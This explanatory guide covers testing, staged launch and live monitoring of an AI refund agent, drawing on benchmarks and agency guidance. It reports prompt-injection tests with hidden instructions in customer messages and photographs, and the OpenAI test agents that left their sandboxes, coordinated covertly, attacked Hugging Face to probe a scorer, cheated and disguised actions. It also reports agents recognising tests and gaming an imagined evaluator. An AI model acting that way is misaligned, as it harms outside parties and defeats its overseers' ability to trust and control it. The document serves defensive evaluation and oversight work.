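With only 25 tasks, the differences in overall success are too uncertain to rank the models, but the pattern of failures is more useful. Sol tended to succeed or fail consistently, whereas Grok passed most of the tasks at least once but none of them every time. A deployer could give Sol the tasks it reliably completes and leave the rest to staff, but would find it much harder to know when to trust Grok. However, Grok did better on approvals. Rupawalla examined nine tasks in which an agent had to get approval before acting. Grok made no unapproved payments in 67 attempts, while the other three models paid without approval, or paid a different amount from the one approved, in 41 of 188.

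Other tests also suggest that customer service is difficult for agents. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), sixteen models completed an average of 56% of customer support tasks, compared with 77% in the next-hardest field, travel. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where agents search a large collection of documents to help bank customers, is 51.3%. The refund agent has an easier job, with one policy and a few tools, so its success rate could be much higher, but the shop can find out only by testing it on its own customers' requests.

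### How many trials are enough

If the refund agent handles 300 test requests without a failure, its failure rate may still be above zero, but the shop can calculate how high it might be.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

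(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, which at 2,000 requests a day could mean about 20 failures a day. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the shop needs about 30,000 clean trials, or 15 days of requests, and the agent could still fail once every five days.

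The shop can use the larger number of trials to test for forbidden outcomes, such as an attempt to pay without a matching order, because fixed checks can score 30,000 runs with little effort. The checks should count every attempt, including those the payment service blocks. But no practical number of trials can establish that forbidden outcomes will never happen, so the payment service has to enforce the limits.

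Wrong decisions on claims need a different test, because the purpose statement allows a few of them. A test that permits no errors would be too strict, since an agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the shop's limit, would pass 300 trials only 22% of the time. With 3,000 trials, the shop can accept up to 20 errors and still have an upper bound on the error rate just below 1%. The same agent would pass this test about 92% of the time. At five minutes a case, reviewing 3,000 cases once takes 250 hours, or $10,000 at $40 an hour, and a second reviewer doubles that.

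The calculation depends on several assumptions that often fail in practice:

- **The trials are independent.** Running 300 requests 100 times each gives 30,000 results but not 30,000 independent trials. If the agent misreads a type of request that isn't among the 300, no amount of repetition will reveal it.
- **The test requests resemble the live ones.** A sample from a quiet week in March may contain few of the disputes that follow Christmas. Small groups are also a problem. If only 15 of the 300 requests are in Spanish, a clean result allows a failure rate of up to 18% for Spanish speakers.
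- **The scoring catches every failure.** If it misses half of them, the bound doubles, and 300 apparently clean trials allow a rate of 2%.
- **The agent stays the same.** After the supplier updates the model, the old trials describe a different agent, and the shop has to test again.

The testers also have to keep test cases out of the material used to build the agent. The *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard had to stop using one agent's results because some examples in the agent's instructions came from the test. The shop could easily make the same mistake by adding its hardest test cases to the agent's instructions as examples. It should therefore set aside some cases that the developers never see.

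### Testing for prompt injection

The rule of three gives little reassurance about attacks, because attackers don't choose their messages at random. If one wording in 10,000 makes the agent pay a false claim, a random test will probably miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every day.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to base test scenarios on realistic threats and to use red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For the refund agent, the most obvious attackers are customers who want money they are not owed. These customers control the message, the photograph and any attached document, so the testers hide instructions in all three. In the trial by Google and the Singapore government, the agent's job was to test other companies' chatbots, so the testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies. In some cases the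 agent followed these instructions and visited arbitrary web addresses.

*INFUSE* (2026) placed hidden instructions in material that agents from several model families read during ordinary tasks. A model judge counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful, and a fixed check counted 15.4%. These averages include some older models and don't predict the rate for a particular agent, but they illustrate how repeated attempts raise the risk. If each of five independent attempts had a 19.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time.

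A successful attack may not disrupt the agent's normal work. GPT-5, one of the older models in *INFUSE*, often treated the hidden instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. If the shop checked only whether customers received the correct refund, it could miss an agent that also sent their data to someone else. The testers therefore need to look for extra actions as well as wrong decisions.

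The test should also include legitimate requests that resemble attacks. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tested three small models on computer network operations, included 10 approved changes among its 130 scenarios to check that the defences still allowed authorised work. The refund agent will receive honest messages such as "your colleague told me yesterday that I'd get my money back". An agent that treated every such message as fraud would do well in a test of only attacks but would refuse honest customers.

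For each attack, the shop records whether the agent attempted the forbidden action and whether another control stopped it. If a customer tricks the agent into trying to send money to a new account and the payment service refuses, the agent still has a weakness. That weakness could cost the shop money if someone later loosens the payment service's rules.

### Realistic and isolated test environments

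Agents need realistic tests because many faults come from the systems around the model. In the Google trial, testers ran an agent against real chatbots, some of them in a protected copy of the live system. They could see how the agent handled slow pages and usage limits, and they found that it had trouble copying long replies accurately because it worked from screenshots. A simpler test that supplied the replies as text would not have revealed this problem.

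A realistic test can cause harm if the agent's tools affect the outside world. IMDA advises organisations to weigh the need for realism against the risk of giving an agent such tools too early. *NetInjectBench* avoided that risk by using mock tools, which recorded what the agent tried to do without changing any real equipment. However, a mock tool reproduces only the problems its programmers thought of.

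The refund agent moves money, so the shop first tests it with a mock payment service. The mock accepts the same requests, applies the same limits and returns the same error messages as the live service, but it can't pay anyone. The testers make it time out, reject valid payments and lose confirmations. They also make the photograph sub-agent answer late, give a wrong description or pass on a malicious instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this kind of deliberate disruption chaos testing.

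The shop adapts old customer requests to make its tests realistic. The testers should replace the names and addresses to protect customers, but keep the spelling mistakes, missing details and changes of subject. Vague instructions are difficult for agents, and two agents that can complete the same share of tasks can still differ in consistency. In *AM-Bench* (2026), when instructions contained ambiguous constraints, two models each completed 49% of tasks at least once in three tries. One succeeded all three times on 31.3% of the tasks, and the other on 25.5%.

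If the payment provider has a test system, the shop connects the agent to it before launch to check that the mock service behaved accurately. The agent still uses its development credentials and has no general internet access, so the shop can't yet test it on a courier's real tracking page.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

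*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, describes how about 1,200 of these agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

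OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already obtained the required answers by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

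OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the shared service, and testing resumed. The agents began attacking Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. An OpenAI security alert prompted an investigation only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

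These tests ran without the monitoring that OpenAI used for much of its other internal work. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI calculated both figures after the event, when it knew what to look for, and METR did not check them. METR's account is also limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

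Reducing the safeguards served a purpose, because testers can't find out whether a model is capable of an attack if it refuses to attempt one. But testers can remove a model's refusals and still keep the controls around it, such as network barriers, monitoring and a way to stop the test. A test without refusals needs stronger controls of this kind than a live product does. In October 2026, Anthropic responded to a smaller problem of this kind by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

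The refund agent is far less likely to break into another company, but the shop can apply the same lessons cheaply. It keeps the spending caps, alerts and stop mechanism in place during tests, and somebody is on call while they run. Separate test runs can't write to the same storage. Every task has an acceptable outcome, even when the request can't be resolved. In that case the agent passes the test by sending the request to staff, so it has no reason to invent an answer.

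The shop also takes its evidence from the mock payment service's records, which the agent can't alter. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale.

### When an agent recognises a test

Even in a well-contained test, an agent may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may adapt their behaviour to get good results under evaluation. If the refund agent is more careful during tests than with real customers, the measured error rate will be too low.

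Rupawalla found some evidence of such reasoning while developing Bank-World. Gemini considered making a single credit of $204, then decided that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and split it. The customer received the right amount, but the agent based its choice on an imagined scoring rule. In another run, an agent described an email as "likely planted" and wondered whether the task was a trap. Such suspicion can also make a score too low, because an agent may disregard information it would use in normal work. Rupawalla removed conspicuous signs of testing and ran more trials. In one task, agents speculated about the evaluation in both successful and unsuccessful attempts, so the speculation alone does not show whether a score is too high or too low.

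The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by removing obvious clues, such as customers named "Test Customer 1", identical order histories and a stream of nothing but fraud attempts. It can also run the same 500 requests twice, with and without these clues. If the agent makes 2 errors with the clues and 15 without them, it is probably responding to the clues. Equal results would be less informative, since the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

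Testing is still useful even if the agent suspects it is being tested. If the agent pays a customer twice in an accurate copy of the live system, the shop has found a fault to fix, whatever the agent believed. Tests of the payment service are also unaffected, because the service rejects an unapproved $101 refund regardless of what the agent suspects. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because asking for approval in every trial shows that the agent can follow the rule, but not that it always will.

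For the refund agent, this uncertainty probably matters less for misread photographs than for rules the agent could ignore. Recognising a test may prompt the agent to look more carefully at a photograph of a lamp, but it does not make a crack easier to see. The shop can therefore trust its measured rate of visual errors more than its test results on rule-following, provided the photographs are representative. For approvals and payments, it needs controls that work even if the agent behaved well only because it was being tested.

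## Deciding on launch and widening use in stages

After testing an agent, an organisation decides at a launch gate whether the results are good enough for real customers, and for how many of them. It judges the results against criteria it wrote beforehand. IMDA recommends a gradual release because it is hard to foresee and test every outcome in advance, so several smaller decisions normally follow the first.

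### The launch gate

Before testing began, the shop decided that the refund agent could make at most 20 wrong decisions in 3,000. Suppose it makes 27. The product team has worked on the agent for months and could easily persuade itself that seven of the errors were borderline. Because the limit is in writing, the team has to ask openly for a weaker one. The shop can still correct a badly chosen limit, but the people who set it must sign the change, and the agent must then pass a test on requests that nobody has used before.

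Bengio and colleagues advise matching the criteria to the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. An agent that only drafts replies for staff can therefore launch with an error rate that would be unacceptable in one that pays customers.

The shop uses the checklist below, and the agent can't handle a live request until every row is complete.

| Criterion | Evidence |
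|---|---|
| The approval covers this agent | Signed purpose statement and risk rating; the shop will launch the same version it tested |
| Wrong decisions are rare enough | At most 20 in 3,000 test requests for up to $100, with separate results for each language |
| Payment limits hold | The payment service blocked every forbidden payment that the agent attempted in 30,000 runs |
| Known attacks fail | For each successful prompt injection, a repair or an outside control, and a repeat test |
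| The stop mechanism works | In a rehearsal, a refund clerk halted the agent within five minutes without help from the product team |
| Monitoring has staff | A rota with a named person and a deputy for every hour the agent runs, and reviewers for the first stage |
| People can take over | Enough trained clerks to handle the agent's share of requests if it stops |
| Customers have a remedy | A notice that they are dealing with an AI, and a working route to human review |
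| The supplier has agreed to the terms | A signed contract that covers logs, notice of changes and incident reports |
| The rollout has rules | Written conditions for moving up a stage and for moving back |
| A retirement plan exists | A list of credentials, sub-agents, memory, scheduled jobs and connections, with the person who will remove each |

The stop mechanism needs a rehearsal because a button that works in a demonstration may not halt payments already in the queue. At the agent's maximum rate of $1,000 a minute, a stop that takes five minutes could cost $5,000. A monitoring plan that lists only "the team" would not pass, because no specific person would be on duty on a Sunday night. Planning the agent's retirement before launch makes sense because the people who connected it to other systems still remember what they connected.

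As the shop agreed when it assigned responsibility, the owner requests the launch, the finance director decides and the head of security can block it. The product team presents the evidence but has no vote. The head of security must give a reason for any veto and say what would lift it. Otherwise, an overly cautious one could delay the launch indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests.

The decision has four possible outcomes:

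- Launch: the agent meets every criterion and starts the first stage of the rollout.
- Launch with limits: the agent does well in English, but the test contained too few Spanish requests to judge. It starts with English only, and ordinary software sends Spanish messages to staff.
- Return for work: most of the 27 errors involve photographs in which packaging hides the damage. The team fixes this and tests again.
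- Abandon: the agent has failed three times, or the team has found that a fixed program can do the job.

An agent that is repeatedly sent back for work and retested can eventually pass by luck. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 3.5% chance of making 20 errors or fewer in 3,000 requests. In ten attempts with fresh requests, its chance of doing so at least once would rise to about 30%, even if the team had fixed nothing. The shop therefore allows three attempts and requires the team to explain what it has changed before each one.

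### Criteria that cannot offset one another

A single combined test score makes agents easy to compare, but it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the shop required an average of 85 out of 100 across five measures. One version of the agent scores 99 for accuracy, 98 for speed, 97 for cost, 95 for politeness and 40 for resistance to attack. It passes with an average of 85.8. Another version scores 90, 82, 80 and 80 on the first four measures and 85 for resistance to attack. It fails with an average of 83.4. The shop would launch the first version, which attackers can easily manipulate, because its high scores on the other measures raise its average.

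Giving security more weight would make that version fail, but under any set of weights, a high enough score elsewhere can still make up for some loss of security. The checklist therefore contains criteria that the agent must meet separately. Scores that offset one another are useful later, for choosing between two versions that have both passed, when the shop can reasonably accept slower replies in exchange for lower costs.

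A long list of separate compulsory tests will hold back good agents as well as bad ones. If a good agent has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all. The shop keeps speed, cost and tone off the list because it can improve them after launch without having seriously harmed anyone.

### From running unseen to acting alone

An agent can start with much less autonomy than it will eventually have. At first it can run alongside staff without showing them its decisions, which engineers often call shadow mode. In this mode, the refund agent receives copies of live requests and decides what it would do, but it has access only to the mock payment service and cannot email anyone. Clerks handle the requests as usual.

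Shadow mode provides a lot of evidence at little risk. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 4% of the 1,800 small requests, reviewers have 72 cases a day to examine, which takes six hours. They also need to sample cases where the two agree, since both can make the same mistake. But shadow mode can't show how a customer would respond to the agent's question about a photograph, because the customer never receives the question. The agent reads real personal data, so its security and data protection controls must be in place before shadow mode starts.

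Next, the agent can make recommendations to the clerk, who decides and makes the payment. After that, the agent can prepare the payment itself and send it once the clerk approves. Finally, it can act alone, with people checking its decisions afterwards.

*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, recommends deciding when to move from one level to the next by recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If these agree over a sustained period, the organisation can replace prior approval with later review, and eventually let the agent act alone. AWS applies this to each type of operation separately, so a good record on small refunds would not justify letting the agent change customers' bank details. Some limits should stay however well the agent performs, because a mistake would have unacceptable consequences. The *Security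 Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams, suggests keeping these decisions in one table, with a row for each workflow.

This evidence is weakest where it relies on the person's decision, because people who have to approve every action may start approving by reflex, as AWS warns. If a clerk accepts 500 recommendations in a row, the agent could be excellent or the clerk could have stopped reading. According to Baker McKenzie, IMDA's updated framework suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. For part of the suggestion stage, the shop also hides the recommendation until the clerk has decided. Agreement in those cases is much better evidence, because the clerk couldn't copy the agent.

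### Widening by user, tool, system or amount

An organisation can also widen an agent's use in ways other than increasing its autonomy. IMDA suggests starting with trained or experienced users, more secure tools, or internal systems where a failure matters less. An agent that handles money can also start with smaller amounts. It is better to widen one of these at a time. If the shop added a courier-tracking tool, opened the agent to Spanish speakers and raised the payment limit in the same week, it would struggle to tell which change had caused a rise in errors.

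GovTech Singapore combined three of these limits when it introduced coding assistants. In the first phase, only its own employees could use the assistants, only on low-risk systems and without external tools, according to Rajah & Tann's summary of version 1.5 of IMDA's framework. During this phase, GovTech built central logging, monitoring and a safe way to connect approved external tools. It also attacked the system to test its safeguards, fixed early technical faults and made the work of human approvers less demanding.

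GovTech therefore used the first phase to limit the damage from any failure and to build the controls that wider use would need. The summary doesn't give the length of the phase, the number of faults or the conditions for ending it, so other organisations can copy the sequence but not the thresholds. Employees of a technology agency are also better than most people at noticing bad code. Starting with experts reduces harm, but their results may overstate how well later users will do.

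### The refund agent from 1% to 100%

After two weeks in shadow mode and two weeks of suggestions, the shop lets the refund agent act on a small share of live requests. The shop chooses these customers at random, because a sample of easy cases would make the agent look better than it is. Staff handle everyone else, so the shop can compare their results with the agent's over the same days.

The shop first uses the rule of three to calculate that it must review about 600 requests (3 ÷ 0.005) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate is 0.5%. This takes 30 days at 1% of requests (20 a day) and 6 days at 5% (100 a day).

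The slower stage reduces the harm that builds up before anyone notices a serious fault, although the shop should expect three failures among those 600 requests in both cases. If the agent wrongly paid every small request for two days, the shop would lose about $1,080 at 1%, $5,400 at 5% and $108,000 at 100%.

At 1%, the shop would therefore need 30 days to learn what it could learn in six days at 5%. It uses the 1% stage as a one-week trial with real money. In that week's 140 requests, the shop would almost certainly find a fault that affects one request in 20, but it has only an even chance of finding one that affects one in 200. The shop stays at 5% for 14 days instead of six to include two weekends and give customers time to complain.

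| Share | Requests a day | Value of small requests a day | Payment cap in 24 hours | Length and review | Move up if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | $540 | $1,000 | 7 days, every decision | At most 3 decisions were wrong |
| 5% | 100 | $2,700 | $4,500 | 14 days, every decision | At most 10 were wrong |
| 25% | 500 | $13,500 | $20,000 | 18 days, 100 random requests a day | At most 20 were wrong over all three stages |
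| 100% | 2,000 | $54,000 | $75,000 | Permanent, under the monitoring plan | – |

The last column counts decisions on requests for up to $100. Over the three limited stages, reviewers check about 3,000 of these, so the agent has to meet the same standard with live customers as it did in testing. The count starts again after a material change.

Moving to the next stage also requires that no forbidden outcome has occurred, no language group has an unexplained excess of errors, and staff have dealt with the complaints from the previous stage. The finance director makes each decision because each one exposes more customers to the agent. At 100%, staff still decide the larger refunds.

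Very rare faults will still go undetected. Finding a fault that affects one in 10,000 requests would take 30,000 requests, or 300 days at 5%, so the shop relies on the payment limits to contain such faults.

### When to move back

Moving an agent back should be easier than moving it up, so the shop doesn't require a meeting to do it. The agent loses the power to pay without approval as soon as a forbidden outcome occurs or reviewers find four or more wrong decisions in one day's 100 reviews. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would reach four errors by chance about once in a year and a half, while one with an error rate of 5% would do so on roughly three days out of four. An agent that exceeds the error limit for its stage goes back to the product team.

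AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also sorts agents into four groups of increasing autonomy. In the first group, an assistant that arranges meetings can only look for free times. In the second, it books a meeting after a person approves, and in the third, it books one by itself when somebody asks. In the fourth, it notices from a summary of a video call that six people want to meet and books the session without being asked. AWS recommends starting in one of the first two groups and advancing gradually.

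If monitoring detects a security event or unusual behaviour, the system should automatically require more human approval or reduce the actions the agent can take. AWS calls this graceful degradation. It lets work continue while people investigate, and it doesn't depend on someone noticing the problem overnight. In serious cases the system can disable the agent.

Falling back to human approval works only if enough people are available. At full use, the refund agent should settle 1,620 small requests a day by itself. If each suddenly needed two minutes of a clerk's time, the approvals would take 54 hours a day. The shop therefore trains clerks from other teams to help and prepares a notice telling customers that refunds will take longer. An attacker might trigger this fallback on purpose, hoping that overworked clerks would approve false claims.

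Clerk approval is also the wrong response if an attacker may control the agent, because the clerk would rely on evidence the agent prepared. The shop instead stops the agent and has clerks open the orders themselves.

### Internal use as a launch

Internal agents should also pass the launch gate, which organisations often reserve for products that customers will see. An agent for employees may have wider access than a public one, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was only testing them. The refund agent's suggestion stage was also internal, but it gave the agent access to real customers' data and influence over their refunds. The shop therefore completed its checklist before that stage, except for the rows that depend on the agent making payments.

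AI developers have another reason to control internal use, because they use each model to help build the next. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic was taking towards them. One step is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The model can be used for other work during the wait.

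For legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that 14-day waits would add only 84 days if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that its developer can't stop. He argues that a company on course for a catastrophe should delay it unconditionally, without first asking competitors for guarantees.

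Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more favourable. His group's model predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these numbers are very uncertain, but he thinks the experiment is useful practice.

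Neither calculation measures how much safer the models would be, which depends on what Anthropic does with the time. The waiting period Amodei describes is also weaker than a launch gate in one respect, because it ends after a fixed time and doesn't require any particular test result. Another of his proposals is closer to a gate, since it would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin using a new frontier model internally.

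### Formalities, commercial pressure and delay

A launch gate can become a formality without anyone deciding to weaken it. If the shop announces the agent's launch date to customers or lets refund staff go before the launch decision, the finance director can no longer send the agent back for more work without embarrassment or a backlog. The shop therefore makes no such commitments until the agent has worked at 100% for three months.

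A record of past launch decisions can reveal careless review. If a company has approved 40 agents in a row without returning or limiting any of them, its teams may be very good at preparing, or its reviewers may not be looking closely. The company can find out by asking someone outside the teams to retest a few of the approved agents.

The pressure to approve a launch is strongest where competitors are close behind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. The Straits Times links the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's recommendation to this pressure and to the demands of investors. Companies do sometimes delay anyway. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Amodei was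 defending his company's record, so the example is better evidence that a developer can withstand such a delay than that the company's decisions are impartial.

Some critics object to gates for the opposite reason, that they delay benefits without reducing harm. The refund agent's figures partly support this objection. At full use, the agent saves staff time worth about $5,400 a day. During the 21 days at 1% and 5%, it saves nothing, because reviewing a decision takes as long as making one. These two stages cost the shop about $113,000 in lost savings.

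Suppose the shop had instead launched at 100% with the same reviewers, and the agent got 5% of small requests wrong. It would make 90 errors a day. Even if all of them were wrong payments of average size, they would total about $2,700 a day, and the reviewers would probably notice within a day or two. So for ordinary, scattered errors, the early stages cost far more than they save.

The main reason for the early stages is to limit losses from faults that reviewers of a random sample could miss, such as a wording that fraudsters discover and share. At 5%, the payment cap limits the loss to $4,500 in 24 hours, compared with $75,000 at full use. The early stages pay for themselves if they prevent about a day and a half of losses at the full cap. They also protect customers from wrong refusals, which cost the shop little but may matter a lot to the people refused. A shop could reasonably start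 at 5% if it is launching its second agent of the same kind and its controls have already worked.

Delay is also more valuable when people use it to fix things. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, or how many Anthropic would have fixed anyway. In Lifland's model, the same postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, so most of its value has to come from the repairs.

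## Monitoring a live agent and the people who oversee it

At full use, most of the refund agent's decisions on its 1,800 small requests take effect before anyone sees them. The shop has to find the bad ones afterwards from records and alerts. It also has to monitor its own staff, because a clerk who has approved 40 refunds in a row may have stopped looking at the photographs.

### What to record

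The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. They also note that an agent can act differently when given the same prompt twice. Operators therefore can't reconstruct a decision by rerunning the request, and have to record the details at the time.

| Record | Example from one refund | What it helps to explain |
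|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message, the photograph and the order | Whether the agent had the right facts |
| Plan | Find the order, check the delivery date, inspect the photograph, decide | Where the agent left the usual procedure |
| Tool call and parameters | A request to pay $30 on one order to the original card | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Paid, with the payment service's reference number | What happened |
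| Approval | The clerk's name, the time, and what the clerk's screen showed | Whether a person decided, and on what evidence |
| Versions | The model, instructions, refund policy and tools in use | Whether a change came before the error |

The plan is weaker evidence than the rest, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its decision. A reviewer can use the plan to decide where to look, then rely on the tool calls to establish what happened.

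The log should also record failed attempts. A $150 payment that the payment service rejects costs nothing, but 30 rejections in one morning suggest an attack or a faulty instruction. The agencies recommend prioritizing cases where a safeguard blocked the agent or a human reviewer refused an action.

If each request takes ten tool calls, the refund agent produces 20,000 log entries a day, or more than seven million a year. The agencies warn that much of an agent's log is repetitive and hard to search. To save space, the shop stores each version of the instructions and refund policy once and records only the version number with each request. Keeping only the failures would be a mistake, because a wrong payment usually looks like a success in the log.

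### Linking records across sub-agents

Suppose the photograph sub-agent describes an undamaged lamp as cracked, and the refund agent pays the refund. The sub-agent's log contains the error, the refund agent's log contains a reasonable decision, and the payment service's log contains a valid payment. The agencies warn that fragmented logs like these can make it hard to tell which component caused a bad outcome.

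The usual remedy is a shared reference number. Ordinary software gives each request a run number and each step within it a step number. The model shouldn't assign these numbers, since it could copy one wrongly. Each step's record also includes the number of the step that started it. The refund agent's software passes the numbers to the sub-agent and the payment service, which write them into their own logs. A reviewer can then start from the payment and follow the numbers back to the photograph. Timestamps alone would not be enough to link the entries, because several requests overlap at any moment.

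Some tools, particularly those that belong to other companies, will not accept a run number. For these, the shop records exactly what it sent and what came back. It then knows where its records have a gap, though it still can't see what happened inside the tool.

### Protecting the records

A complete log holds a copy of nearly everything the agent has read, so anyone who steals it gets customers' messages, addresses and photographs. A credential in the log would be worse, because the thief could use it to act. The shop's logging software therefore removes credentials and card numbers before storing anything. It also keeps photographs in a separate store with tighter access, hides customers' names from reviewers who don't need them, and records who opens each log.

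The agent must not be able to edit the record of its actions. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, which means a separate service has to record each tool call as it passes. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. This can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased, so the shop uses the hold to check what it must delete and does not treat it as a reason to refuse. It also deletes the text of messages sooner than payment records, which contain less personal information.

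Logs can also carry attacks. A prompt injection in a customer's message stays in the log, where any model that summarises the logs will read it, so the shop gives any such model no tools that can change anything.

### Quality, security, drift and people outside

A single dashboard would be easy to misread. Faster refunds and higher customer ratings could mean that the agent is improving, or that fraudsters have found a wording that always gets them a refund. The shop therefore monitors the agent for four separate purposes and assigns each to someone who can recognize a problem in that area.

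| Purpose | Signals for the refund agent | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Wrong decisions in a sample, cases passed to staff, time to settle a claim | Refund team |
| Security | Blocked payments, attempts to open unrelated orders, changes to permissions | Security team |
| Drift | Error rates compared with those at approval, results on a fixed set of requests | Product team |
| Effects on people outside | Reversed refusals by language, complaints, customers who give up | A customer service manager outside the refund team |

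The last of these is the easiest to neglect, because the people affected may never contact the shop. If the agent refuses a customer's honest $30 claim, the customer may decide an appeal isn't worth the trouble. Reviewers therefore re-decide a sample of refused claims without seeing the agent's reasons, and compare how often they would reverse refusals in each language. As in testing, a random sample would contain too few Spanish cases, so the shop draws extra ones. Some affected people aren't customers. A courier could lose the shop's business if the agent too readily blames broken lamps on delivery.

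### Detecting drift

The rollout rule suspends unapproved payments after four wrong decisions in a day's 100 reviews. This works for sudden, serious faults but is slow to catch a gradual decline. If the error rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, the rule would trigger on only about one day in seven.

The shop therefore adds a weekly rule to investigate if reviewers find nine or more errors among the week's 700 decisions. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% would trigger the rule by chance about once in two years, while an agent at 2% would trigger it in about 94% of weeks. An agent at exactly 1%, the most the purpose statement allows, would trigger it about one week in four, which seems reasonable for an agent already at the limit.

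The error rate can rise because the agent has changed or because customers are sending more difficult claims, as they may after Christmas. To tell the two apart, the shop runs the same 300 test requests every night, with a copy of the agent's current memory and the mock payment service. If errors rise only among live requests, customers' requests have probably changed. If they also rise among the test requests, the cause is probably a change in the agent.

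A fixed test can still miss a real change. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for two months that its work had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that the cause was three faults in the surrounding software, not the models. One was a bug in a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour. The bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive.

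A nightly test that ran each request without a pause would never have triggered that bug. The refund agent could develop a similar fault that affects only customers who take two hours to find their photograph, so some of the shop's test requests include long pauses. The case also shows why the shop should take a rise in complaints seriously even when the supplier says it has not changed the model.

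Some drift is easier to detect by exact comparison than with statistics. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with the approved ones before it acts, and regularly auditing changes to its identity and privileges. For the refund agent, a short program can compare the live instructions and permissions with the approved versions every hour.

### Thresholds, anomaly detection and monitoring by another model

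A fixed threshold triggers an alert when a number passes a set limit, such as five rejected payments in an hour. Staff can understand it immediately, and an attacker can't prevent the alert with persuasive text. But it detects only problems that affect the numbers someone chose to track. Fraudsters who each claim $30 for an undamaged lamp would stay below every limit on amounts and rates.

Anomaly detection compares the agent's behaviour with its normal pattern. It could detect that refunds for one lamp had tripled, even if nobody had set a limit for that lamp. It also flags harmless events, such as a sale or a delivery strike. It misses faults that were present from the beginning, because they are part of the normal pattern. If the system keeps updating that pattern, it can miss slow drift too. The agencies add that an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity can escape detection tools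 tuned to normal behaviour.

A second model can read the whole conversation and judge whether the agent's action made sense. It might notice that the agent accepted the words "approved by staff" in a photograph, even though the payment figures would look normal. But like a model that judges test results, it can share the agent's weaknesses.

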